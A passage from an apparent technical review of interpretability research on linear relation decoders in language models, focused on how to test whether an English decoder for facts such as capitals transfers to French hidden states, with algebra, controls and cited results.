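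Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of why subject states would contain facts in a linear form at all. They consider $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where $g_r(x)$ is the answer for subject $x$ under relation $r$. In their construction, the vector for a subject contains a separate block of coordinates for each relation, and each block holds a code for the answer:

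$$s_x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} E_r\,a_{g_r(x)}$$

Here $a_{g_r(x)}$ is the code for the answer, and $E_r$ puts it in the block for relation $r$. Because the blocks do not overlap, multiplying $s_x$ by $E_r^{\top}$ recovers only that code. In this account, a relation decoder reads one block, and the MLP only has to select the block for the relation in the prompt, without storing facts itself.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts this way with vectors of $6R\log N + 1$ numbers. The vectors' length grows in proportion to the number of relations, but only logarithmically with the number of subjects. A model could instead give subjects arbitrary vectors and store the facts in its MLP or attention weights, but those weights would then have to grow with the number of facts.

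The proof shows that such a solution exists. To test whether training finds it, the researchers trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for 16 relations, and a linear map for each relation recovered almost every answer from the subject's vector. When they fixed the vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network, the network needed vectors of 512 numbers, and the linear maps did no better than chance. In another test, they replaced all the facts with new ones and recomputed the subject vectors to match. The network gave many correct answers without retraining, so its MLP had learned to select a block and had not just memorised the old facts.

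All the relations in this experiment had the same possible answers. A linear map can therefore distinguish relations of the same kind, as it did in arithmetic. But the facts were random, so one answer about a subject gave no clue to another. In real data, a country's capital is often its largest city, and a model might save space by storing the two together. If so, the theory would be compatible with decoders that read fairly broad properties.

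When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, about 80% of the networks' errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. The decoder for capitals made a similar error when it gave Geneva for Switzerland, although the cause may be different.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linear structure in five pretrained models by training linear maps from subject states to the output layer's vector for the answer. In the three models tested on a set of facts from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55% of cases. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14 to 18%. These results show that a linear map can extract the answers from the subject states, but not that the models retrieve them by selecting blocks.

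### What would distinguish a relation from a property

For a fixed relation, "the capital of X" is a property of X, so the disagreement is about how specific the decoder is. A decoder for capitals should give Canberra for Australia, and a decoder for largest cities should give Sydney. If both gave the same city, neither would have captured its relation, even if they scored well on countries like France, where the capital is also the largest city.

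Capitals and largest cities are the best available test among facts about named things. Fathers and mothers would be a better pair, since the dataset lists both parents for 748 people and the two answers always differ, but the decoders for both relations rarely work, so there is little to compare.

Editing could provide another test. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a hidden state in their small transformers to change the answer to one relation, and found that the answers to the others mostly stayed the same when the vectors were long enough. The causality score of Hernandez and colleagues measures only whether the intended answer changes. An edit can make a model give Tokyo as the capital of France by changing the capital alone, or by making the hidden state for France resemble the one for Japan in every respect. In the second case, the model would probably also give the yen as France's currency.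 An edit that changed the capital but not the currency or the largest city would be strong evidence that the decoder reads a specific relation.

### Predicting which decoders work

Even a broad decoder needs the answer to be in the subject state, in a form that a linear map can read. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that decoders work better when the subject brings the answer to mind more readily. To measure this, they built an "entity lens" from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They averaged the model's Jacobians over reference entities of the same type, such as other countries, and applied them to the difference between the subject and each reference:

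$$\text{lens}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

Here $s_e$ is the state of the subject under study, and the $s_i$ are the states of the $n$ references. The output layer converts the result into a ranking of tokens. The researchers then checked the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about a relation, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The lens uses neither the wording of the relation nor examples of its objects.

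Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank of the answer predicted how faithful the relation's decoder was, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). Much of the variation between relations may therefore come from what the model associates with the subjects rather than from the relations themselves.

As a check, Rohweder and colleagues had the model generate open-ended text about each subject and counted how often the answer appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, but the father appeared for only 11% of people. The capital appeared for just 29% of countries, although the decoder for capitals is one of the most faithful. A subject state can evidently contain a fact in linear form even when the model is unlikely to include that fact in text about the subject.

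The correlation of 0.74 is not very robust. Without the correction of the tokenization error in two relations about years, it would have been 0.42. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in three of those, sending the subject state straight to the output layer predicted faithfulness about as well or better. In Qwen3 8B, different wordings of the neutral prompt gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73.

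The choice of references can also push an answer down the ranking. For people who speak French, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the references spoke French and 665 when all of them did, because the subtraction removes what the references share with the subject. A version of the lens without the subtraction avoids this problem and predicted faithfulness equally well.

### Shared answers and ambiguous names

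The relations also differ in how many subjects share each answer. Each capital belongs to one country, but a continent in the dataset has 189 landmarks on average. On its own, the number of subjects per answer correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), but it is more useful for explaining where the lens makes errors.

The decoders for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicted. Gender is easy to guess because there are only two possible answers, even though nobody is known chiefly for having a male or female name. The continent is even easier to guess because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so Merullo and colleagues left that relation out of their analysis.

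The decoders for fathers, mothers and chief executives fell 26 to 38 points short of the prediction. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and nearly every answer fits only one subject. That uniqueness cannot be the whole explanation, since each capital also fits only one subject. But the dataset has few capitals, and most of their names occur often in text.

The lens was also poor at predicting which individual facts a decoder would get right. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's results and the decoder's was 0.24, and for some relations the correlation was negative. One reason is that the model may associate a name with something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top result was the start of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm with the same surname is known for its whistleblowing service. The star "rho01 Cnc"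 produced words about machining, where CNC means computerised numerical control. A name could be ambiguous in one language and not in another, and a decoder would then fail even if the languages shared the relation.

### How often the fact appears in training data

To look for an explanation in the training data, Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations appeared together in the text used to train two OLMo models and GPT-J. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with a more lenient version of the causality score, which does not require the intended object to become the top prediction. Separate counts of subjects and objects had lower correlations, 0.66 and 0.59, so it seems to matter that the text mentions the two together.

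The average score was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. This also held for OLMo checkpoints saved earlier in training. Relations that were common enough already had good decoders after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training.

A model can learn rarer facts without representing them in this form. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples in the prompt. The causality score was 44%. How the model retrieves such facts is still unclear.

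Merullo and colleagues caution that their result is a correlation. Showing that frequency causes linearity would require training models on altered data. The strength of the relationship also depends on the measure. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, lower than for the entity lens. They counted co-occurrence by whole document and measured faithfulness instead of causality, so their figure does not directly contradict the one from Merullo and colleagues.

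Frequency could seriously complicate comparisons between languages. In a model trained mostly on English, "Germany" and "Berlin" will have appeared together far more often than "Allemagne" and "Berlin". If a decoder works only when a fact is common in that decoder's language, French decoders will fail on many facts where English ones succeed. If English text also helps to form the French representation, the difference should be smaller. Merullo and colleagues counted only the English names, so their counts cannot show which is true.

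### Changing the wording of the question

Valer and colleagues tested whether a linear relation depends on how the question is phrased, using the classifier described earlier, which doesn't require the Jacobian. They trained it to predict the model's full probability distribution when asked a question about a sentence. The classifier's only input is the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question, so it can succeed only if that state already contains the answer in linear form.

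One of the questions was which language a sentence is written in, and it was posed in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's agreement with the model's top answer, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for the English question, 0.90 for the Italian, 0.95 for the Spanish and 0.97 for the Chinese. Agreement was much lower for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, at 0.62 for English, 0.65 for Chinese and 0.51 for both Italian and Spanish. Changing the possible answers to a question about truth from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" made almost no difference in the middle layers of either model, but it did affect Gemma's earlier layers.

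The results for Llama suggest that a linear relation can still hold when the question is translated. However, Valer and colleagues trained a new classifier for each wording, so the results show fit within each language, not transfer of one classifier between languages. They also translated only the question, not the sentences, so the results don't show what happens when the subject changes from "Germany" to "Allemagne". The four qualities they studied, such as tense and truth, belong to whole sentences and may behave differently from facts about a named country.

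## How to test whether a decoder transfers to another language

When a researcher applies an English decoder for capitals to "La capitale de l'Allemagne est", both the country's name and the wording around it differ from the prompts used to build the decoder. The expected answer may differ too, since many capitals have a different name in French. Any of these changes could cause the decoder to fail, so a good test makes them one at a time.

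### Changing the subject, the wording or the answer

Each row of the table applies the same English decoder, built from prompts such as "The capital of France is".

| Test prompt | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of the United Kingdom is | London | What a change of wording costs within English |
| The capital of Royaume-Uni is | London | Whether the decoder can read the state of a French name |
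| La capitale de United Kingdom est | London | Whether French wording alters the subject state |
| La capitale du Royaume-Uni est | London | Whether the decoder recovers the fact from ordinary French |
| La capitale du Royaume-Uni est | Londres | Whether it also gives the answer in French |

Models can handle the mixed prompts. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the English names of subjects into prompts in other languages. The models then recalled more facts, and their answers agreed more often across languages.

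Only the words before the subject in a test prompt can affect the subject state. A researcher can remove their influence by running the model on the subject's name alone. Hernandez and colleagues found that their decoders did about as well on bare names. But a bare name does not always identify the language. "Canada", unlike "Allemagne", could be English or French.

The last two rows use the same subject state and decoder output and differ only in scoring, so it is worth counting separately how often the decoder returns the English name, the French name, and neither.

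### When an English decoder works on French states

Some algebra shows what the two languages must have in common for a decoder to transfer. Let $A$ stand for English and $B$ for French, and write the English decoder as $o_A = W_A s_A + b_A$, with the factor $\beta$ included in $W_A$. Suppose that the same two conversions hold for every country:

$$s_B = Q s_A + t \qquad o_B = P o_A + u$$

The matrix $Q$ and the offset $t$ turn the English subject state of a country into its French one. $P$ and $u$ do the same for the final state, from which the output layer predicts the answer. If $Q$ has an inverse, the English state is $s_A = Q^{-1}(s_B - t)$. Putting this into the English decoder and converting the result to French gives

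$$o_B = P\left[W_A Q^{-1}(s_B - t) + b_A\right] + u$$

so the French decoder is

$$W_B = P W_A Q^{-1} \qquad b_B = P b_A + u - P W_A Q^{-1} t$$

Under these assumptions, a relation that is linear in English must also be linear in French. But $W_B$ may look nothing like $W_A$, so the English decoder may still fail on French states. Its output for a French state is

$$W_A s_B + b_A = (W_A s_A + b_A) + W_A(Q - I)s_A + W_A t$$

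where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The part in brackets is the correct English result, and the other two terms are errors. The decoder works unchanged if these errors are too small to alter which capital gets the highest score.

This can happen even when the French and English states are quite different, because $W_A$ is insensitive to many directions. Hernandez and colleagues needed only 68 of GPT-J's 4,096 directions to edit capitals. Large differences between the languages in the remaining directions might do no harm.

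If $Q$ is close to the identity, the only error left is $W_A t$, which is the same for every country. A researcher can estimate $t$ by subtracting the mean English state from the mean French state, and then subtract this estimate from each French state. If $Q$ changes the directions that $W_A$ reads, the error differs from country to country, so no single subtraction will correct it and the researcher has to learn a map that reverses $Q$. If no single $Q$ and $t$ fit all countries, a learned linear map will fail for some of them, even if a decoder built from French prompts works.

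These repairs apply to the subject state and produce an English answer. Turning "London" into "Londres" requires $P$ and $u$. A fixed $u$ may be a fair approximation, because *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly constant differences between the output vectors of words and their translations, although the pattern is less clear for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

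The formulas also give a quick way to locate a failure. If $P$ and $Q$ are both close to the identity, then $W_B \approx W_A$, and the languages differ mainly in the added vector $b$. The English matrix should then work on French states once the French $b$ replaces the English one. If it still fails, the difference in $b$ does not fully explain the failure.

### Edits and predictions can transfer differently

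The causality score depends on edits, and an edit is a difference between two subject states, so the offset cancels:

$$s'_B - s_B = (Q s'_A + t) - (Q s_A + t) = Q(s'_A - s_A)$$

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this rule to move vectors between models. They apply the forward map, here $Q$, to a direction that they add to a hidden state. They apply the transpose of the reverse map to a probe, which is a vector that turns a hidden state into a score. Each row of a decoder's matrix acts like a probe, so $W_B$ contains $Q^{-1}$.

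If edits computed from an English decoder work in French while its predictions fail, a constant offset is therefore a likely cause. The predictions could also work while the edits fail. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. The steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most were inconclusive on their own. These transfers were between models, not languages, but they are a good reason to measure both faithfulness and causality.

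### An example with two coordinates

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, $W$ is the identity and $b$ is zero. The output layer takes the score for Paris from the first coordinate and the score for Berlin from the second. In English, France has the state $(1, 0.2)$ and Germany has $(0.2, 1)$, so the decoder gets both capitals right. The table shows the same decoder's results when the states in French differ from these in one of two ways.

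| Subject states | France | Germany | Decoder's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | Paris, Berlin |
| French, with an offset of (0, 1) | (1, 1.2) | (0.2, 2) | Berlin, Berlin |
| The same, after removing the offset | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | Paris, Berlin |
| French, with the coordinates swapped | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0.2) | Berlin, Paris |

With the offset, the decoder answers Berlin for every country, so its 50% score is not evidence of partial transfer. The average English state is $(0.6, 0.6)$ and the average French state is $(0.6, 1.6)$, so subtracting the difference of $(0, 1)$ from each French state restores both answers. The formula for $b_B$ gives the same correction, since the French decoder has the same matrix and an added vector of $(0, -1)$.

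The direction of an offset matters more than its size. An offset of $(1, 1)$ is longer than $(0, 1)$ but raises both scores equally, so the decoder would still be right about both countries.

Both averages must also be taken over the same countries. If the French average included only France, the estimated offset would be $(0.4, 0.6)$. Subtracting it would leave France at $(0.6, 0.6)$, a tie between Paris and Berlin, because it would also remove part of what identifies France.

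Swapping the coordinates makes both answers wrong. After the swap, the French average equals the English one, so subtracting the difference between the averages changes nothing. A learned map that swaps the coordinates back would restore both correct answers.

### Mean shifts and learned maps in practice

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, compared these three kinds of transfer on a different task. They trained linear classifiers on a model's hidden state at the end of each question to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They used questions in eight languages and applied each language's classifier to the other seven.

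In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer worked best, the English classifier was 89% accurate on English and 79% on Khmer. Shifting the new language's states so that their mean matched that of the classifier's language improved transfer considerably across layers. A learned linear map nearly closed the remaining gap. Much, but not all, of the difference between languages on this task was therefore a constant offset.

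A test on capitals is harder to pass, because the decoder has to choose among many cities, while a classifier with two answers can be right half the time by guessing. Xiao and colleagues also fitted and tested their maps on different questions from the same dataset, so the maps may have become specialised in questions of that kind. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by fitting their maps on text unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment, so the maps could not learn the answers. For capitals, a researcher could fit the map on translated sentences that do not mention countries.

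Researchers should judge an alignment by the decoder's answers as well as by how closely it reproduces the target states. When Zhou and colleagues mapped hidden states between models of different languages, a rotation led to the right translation for 89% of test sentences. An unrestricted linear map did so for 81%, even though its output was closer to the target states on average. Such a map can reduce the average error by stretching or shrinking some directions, but this changes the angles between states, and a decoder could lose information in the same way.

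### What word analogies imply about the map between languages

Older work on word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector, gives a condition under which an affine map between languages (a matrix plus an offset) exists. Embeddings often represent analogies as equal differences between vectors:

$$x_{\text{Paris}} - x_{\text{France}} = x_{\text{Berlin}} - x_{\text{Germany}}$$

*Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Peng, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a map between two languages preserves all such equalities if and only if it is affine. An affine map preserves them because its offset cancels in each difference and the same matrix multiplies both sides.

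The proof of the other direction first shifts the coordinates so that the map $M$ sends the zero vector to zero. For any vectors $x$ and $y$, the equality $(x + y) - y = x - 0$ is an analogy, so a map that preserves analogies must satisfy $M(x + y) - M(y) = M(x)$. Adding two vectors before applying $M$ therefore gives the same result as adding them afterwards. A similar argument shows that $M$ preserves multiplication by a number, so $M$ is linear. Undoing the shift brings back the offset. The proof treats the space as continuous, although a real vocabulary is a finite set of points.

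To test the result on real embeddings, Peng and colleagues collected analogies in twelve languages. The map between two languages was generally closer to linear when analogies were better preserved between them. For analogies about capitals, the rank correlation was 0.65, 0.78 or 0.96, depending on the set of embeddings.

An analogy, such as country to capital, is a simple relation decoder whose matrix is the identity and whose added vector is the difference between capital and country. In word embeddings, subjects and answers occupy the same space, so $P = Q$ and $u = t$. The transfer formulas give $W_B = Q I Q^{-1} = I$ and $b_B = Q b_A$. The relation is therefore still a constant difference in the new language, but that difference may point in another direction.

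The theorem is less informative about decoders for language models. A constant difference between country and capital was a poor decoder in GPT-J. The theorem also requires the map to preserve every analogy, not just those about capitals, but separate English and French decoders for capitals could both work without any affine map between the full sets of states. Peng and colleagues also suggest that analogies may hold only among nearby words, in which case no single linear map fits the whole vocabulary. A map fitted on European countries might then fail on others.

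### Controls

Before testing transfer to French, researchers should check that a French decoder works on French. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) illustrates the risk of skipping this check. Rahbar trained classifiers to recognise correct subject–verb agreement in 17 languages and found that they transferred worse between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But the classifiers for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which are among the most distant languages in the sample, did no better than chance on their own languages. Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Part of that change may come from the narrower range of distances, so it is unclear how much of the original pattern was due to the faulty classifiers.

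Even a good decoder loses some accuracy when the prompt changes, so an English paraphrase gives a fairer ceiling than the original prompt. For example, a researcher could apply a decoder built from "The capital of {} is" to states from "What is the capital of {}?". A few countries have two English names, such as Myanmar and Burma, so the researcher could also test the effect of changing the subject's name. Small differences from the ceiling mean little, because the faithfulness of decoders for capitals in GPT-J had a standard deviation of 7 to 9 percentage points between random draws of the examples, even with the wording fixed.

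The next control is a decoder for another relation, because Christ and colleagues found that some decoders also work on relations they were not built for. This control can use countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. If the English decoder for largest cities outputs the capital from hidden states from French prompts as often as the English decoder for capitals does, the languages may share only an association between countries and cities.

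Testing $b$ alone shows how much of the score requires no information about the subject. This probably matters little for capitals, but Xia and Kalita found that in eight languages $b$ did well on the colours of things without the matrix. An English decoder for colours could therefore appear to transfer without using any information from the French subject state.

Shuffling the subjects breaks the link between each country and its answer while keeping everything else the same. Valer and colleagues did this for their classifiers by permuting the hidden states. For the tense of a sentence, the classifier for Gemma-2-2B had a divergence of 0.23 from the model's probabilities, compared with 1.70 for the shuffled version. For whether a sentence is subjective, the classifier's divergence was almost as low, at 0.26, but the shuffled version's was even lower, at 0.16. Both versions matched the model's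 top answers poorly on that question, scoring 0.50. The model gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, so there was little for either version to predict.

For aligned transfer, the pairs to shuffle are the ones used to fit the map, so that "France" might be paired with "Allemagne". If the decoder still scores well on the countries used for fitting, the correct answers are coming from the map. In a separate experiment, Rahbar trained a language model to make its hidden states resemble recordings of brain activity. The similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.34, but training on recordings that no longer matched the sentences still raised it as high as 0.31, so the increase to 0.34 was not by itself strong evidence of a real correspondence.

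Names that are the same in both languages need separate scores, because the decoder may be responding to familiar spelling. French and English provide examples of all four combinations:

| | Capital spelled alike | Capital spelled differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Country spelled alike** | Canada: Ottawa | Portugal: Lisbon, Lisbonne |
| **Country spelled differently** | Germany, Allemagne: Berlin | United Kingdom, Royaume-Uni: London, Londres |

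A correct answer for Canada is weak evidence of transfer, since the model may process nearly the same tokens in both languages. The United Kingdom is a better test because its name differs more between languages. Names that are spelled differently can still begin with the same token, so researchers should check the tokenizer's output as well as the spelling.

The layer and $\beta$ should come from English data alone, because choosing the values that work best in French would raise the transfer score. In a study of many languages, the number of languages matters more than the number of pairs. Rahbar's 17 languages formed 272 ordered pairs. The effect of steering appeared to weaken with distance when the analysis treated these pairs as independent (p = 0.0006), but the p-value rose to 0.155 when it used languages as the unit.

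### The bias from testing only shared facts

Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model recalled correctly. A test across languages might extend this rule by keeping only countries whose capital the model recalls correctly in both English and French. That excludes cases where the model lacks the fact, but it also tends to select countries whose names the model already connects across the two languages.

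Liu and colleagues found evidence of such a connection in 12 models, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked each model to translate the subjects and objects of the facts. When a model recalled a fact in both of two languages, it could usually translate the subject or the object in at least one direction. Across language pairs, the ability to translate subjects and consistent recall had a correlation above 0.7. A country whose name the model can translate seems more likely to have similar hidden states in both languages, though these results don't prove that the states match.

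Including facts that the model knows only in English could change the transfer score substantially. Suppose a model knows 100 capitals in English and 60 of them in French. If the English decoder succeeds on 54 of those 60 French names but on only 8 of the other 40, it scores 90% on the shared facts and 62% overall. The 90% score is the right one for describing how the model recalls facts it knows in both languages, but it would be a misleading estimate of how much of the model's English knowledge is available in French.

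Reporting the two groups separately avoids the problem. For the 40 facts that the model recalls only in English, the test must compare the decoder's output with the correct capital, because matching the model's wrong French answer would not be a success.

### Five explanations and what they predict

A decoder could transfer for several reasons, and only some of them involve a common representation of the relation.

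In the simplest case, the model has one map for capitals and gives "Germany" and "Allemagne" nearly the same subject state. The map may instead be the same only after a change of coordinates, as in the two-dimensional example. Or the model may convert the French name into an English form, recall the capital and then translate the answer. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of processing, and *Paths Not Taken* (2025) likewise treats recall and translation as separate steps that can each fail.

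The remaining two explanations assume that the languages share less. The decoder may read a broad property, such as the cities associated with a country, which the model represents the same way in both languages. Or each language may have its own map, and the decoder may produce some correct answers because names such as "Canada" and "Berlin" are the same in both.

| Explanation | English decoder, unchanged | After alignment | Names that differ |
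|---|---|---|---|
| One map, shared subject states | Near the paraphrase ceiling | Little further gain | About as good as shared names |
| One map, different coordinates | Below the ceiling | Near the ceiling, including for new countries | Improve with alignment |
| Conversion to English | Near the ceiling, once conversion is complete | Little further gain | Good if the model can translate them |
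| Broad property | Good mainly where the capital is also the city most associated with the country | Confusions between cities remain | About as good as shared names |
| Separate maps, shared names | Good mainly for shared names | Little gain for new countries | Poor |

Partial transfer is compatible with all five explanations. Suppose the English decoder outputs the correct capital for half of the countries when applied to hidden states from French prompts. The model may share subject states across the two languages only for well-known countries, or an offset may have changed the answer for the rest. The model may also have converted only half of the names to English. The decoder may be outputting each country's best-known city, which is the capital in half of the cases, or half of the countries may have the same name in both languages.

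The controls can narrow down the possible explanations. Comparing scores by spelling tests the role of shared names, and a decoder for largest cities tests for the broad property. If alignment improves scores for countries outside the fitting data, that suggests the languages use different coordinates. More than one explanation may be true. For instance, the languages could share a broad property but represent it in different coordinates.

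Shared subject states and conversion to English are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Once the model has converted "Allemagne" into something equivalent to "Germany", an English decoder will work on it just as well as if the model used a common form for all languages, so even perfect transfer would fit both explanations. Testing an earlier layer doesn't distinguish them, because a model that uses a common form also needs some layers to build it from the French tokens. Comparing French with Spanish doesn't either, since the model might convert both to English.

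Ambiguous English names might help show whether the model passes through English words. "Turkey" is also the name of a bird, while the French "Turquie" refers only to the country. If the model's hidden state for "Turquie" showed traces of the bird, that would suggest the model had passed through the English word. Finding no such traces would be less informative, because the model could convert a name to its English meaning without representing the English word.

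## Whether a subject is represented alike in different languages

An English decoder can get "Berlin" from the state of "Allemagne" only if that state encodes the capital much as the state of "Germany" does. "Germany", "Allemagne" and the Japanese "ドイツ" are split into different tokens, so any similarity between their subject states must come from what the model has learned about how the names are used. Most research on this is indirect and tests which names a model can translate and which facts it can recall. The studies that compare hidden states mostly use whole sentences.

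### Translating names and recalling facts

Liu and colleagues used translation to test whether models connect names across the study's 17 languages. A typical prompt gave the Japanese and English names of France, Serbia and Italy, followed by the Japanese name of the United Kingdom. The model passed if its output contained the full English name, which is stricter than checking only the first token. The alignment score for each of the 136 language pairs was the average accuracy in the two directions, calculated separately for subjects and objects.

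The researchers compared these scores with the consistency of the model's answers:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{facts recalled in both languages}}{\text{facts recalled in at least one of them}}$$

A model that recalls 100 capitals in English and 60 of the same capitals in French would score 60% on consistency. Across language pairs, consistency correlated above 0.7 with subject alignment and above 0.5 with object alignment. The amount of training text could explain part of these correlations. A model trained on little Hebrew will probably be worse both at translating Hebrew names and at recalling facts in Hebrew, even if neither ability depends on the other.

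Liu and colleagues also examined individual facts. They counted a fact as aligned if the model could translate its subject or its object in at least one direction. In the Gemma and Qwen models, more than 99% of the consistent facts were aligned. This is limited evidence of a link between alignment and consistency, because nearly every fact was aligned in the larger models, consistent or not. In Gemma 3 12B, more than 99% of cases were aligned, but the model recalled only 64% in both languages. OLMo-2 13B, which was trained mainly on English, is more informative because 12% of its cases were not aligned. Fewer than 10% of those were consistent, compared with at least a quarter of the aligned ones.

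Translation is an imperfect guide to the subject state. A model prompted to translate a subject's name may find the other name through steps that it does not carry out when it completes "La capitale de l'Allemagne est". It could also have nearly the same state for both names but misspell one of them in its output.

To find out how much the names matter, the researchers put the English name into prompts in other languages, either in place of the original name or in brackets after it. A French prompt would contain "Germany" or "Allemagne (Germany)". The table shows the results for five of the 12 models.

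| Model | Recall: original name | English name | Both names | Consistency: original name | English name | Both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 81% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 75% | 76% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 68% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% | 39% | 52% | 55% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 27% | 28% | 31% | 27% | 24% | 28% |

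Adding the English name helped OLMo-2 13B most and changed little in the multilingual models. Across models, the gains were larger for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. OLMo-2 13B evidently stores many facts that it fails to recall from the non-English name alone. It still failed on 44% of facts with both names in the prompt, so the name is only one of the obstacles. Some of the increase in consistency is unsurprising, since the prompts in every language then contain the same name.

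Liu and colleagues then ran intermediate hidden states through the output layer and tracked the rank of the correct answer in seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 13B, adding the English name improved the answer's rank in all seven. The model had better access to the answer, but the test did not compare the hidden state for "Allemagne" with the one for "Germany".

### Facts learned mostly from English

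A model may recall a fact in French because its training text stated the fact in French, or because it learned the fact from English text and can reach it from the French name. Only the second case requires a connection between the French and English names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tried to distinguish these cases in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public and mostly English. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the object, and tested which facts the model could recall at successive stages of training.

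Frequency explained most of the results. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of recalling a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, with a correlation of 0.93 across all languages. Merullo and colleagues had found a similar link between frequency and linear decoders in English.

The researchers then looked for facts that the model recalled even though they were rare in the language of the prompt. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest, and collected the recalled facts below it. They found 7 in English, 134 in French, 209 in Arabic and 238 in Korean. Most were frequent in English, which suggests that the model had learned them in English. However, the thresholds ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, so some of the Arabic facts counted as rare may not be very rare.

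These facts were concentrated in relations that link named entities and have few possible answers, such as continent and religion. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, they covered more relations, including a person's country of citizenship. The researchers attribute this to similar names, such as "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish. Guessing could account for some of the results, because a model can often name the right continent or religion without knowing the specific fact.

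Shared script seemed to matter more than shared ancestry. Recall stopped improving early in training in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, while it continued to improve in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses Latin letters. Shared spelling makes frequency harder to measure, because a document that mentions "France" and "Paris" counts towards both English and French. The researchers found that this did not change their main conclusions.

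Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had more control over what the model had read because they taught it invented facts. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 facts for each of five relations, using a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. One fact was that the capital of a country called Kalindor is Nowy Targ. They then trained the model on half of the facts with ordinary English prompts, which taught it what the symbol meant, and tested it on the other half.

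The model could often recall those remaining facts when the researchers asked in German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese but left the names in English. It gave the correct answers the highest probability in Spanish, then German, Japanese and Chinese. Translating the names as well made a much bigger difference, and the model could no longer recall the facts.

The experiment shows that a fact learned under one name does not automatically become available under another. It does not show which name caused the failure, because the researchers translated both the subject and the answer. A model might recognise the Japanese spelling of Kalindor but be unable to produce the Japanese spelling of Nowy Targ. Invented names are also an extreme case. The model had never seen text connecting the two spellings of Kalindor, while it must have seen "Germany" and "ドイツ" in many similar contexts.

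*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) isolates the effect of names by keeping the question in one language and changing only the script of the two names the model must match. Activation patching showed that the model's judgement was very sensitive to middle-layer activations at the second name. Relation decoders usually take the subject state from the middle layers too, but judging whether two names match is a different task from recalling a fact such as a capital.

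### Similarity and offsets in hidden states

Comparing hidden states directly requires a baseline. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can be high even for unrelated sentences if all the states in a layer have a large component in common. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) therefore subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations:

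$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(s_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(u_i, v_i)$$

Here $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the states of a sentence and its translation, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the states of two unrelated sentences in the same two languages. The paper applies the same comparison to activations inside the layers, finds that translations have relatively similar activations, and takes this as evidence of a common space of meanings. But a sentence gives the model many more clues to its meaning than a name does, so the subject states of "Germany" and "Allemagne" could be less alike.

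In the pretraining study of OLMo-7B, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison, measuring the cosine similarity between the model's states for each prompt and its English version at the last token, averaged over all layers. For facts that were rare in a language, the states were closer to the English ones when the model recalled the fact than when it did not. This difference became clear after about 50,000 training steps. Shared subject states may not fully explain it, because the model prepares its answer at the last token, and preparing the same answer in both languages could also make the states more alike. For the facts that the model failed to recall, similarity to English also rose during training, but recall did not improve.

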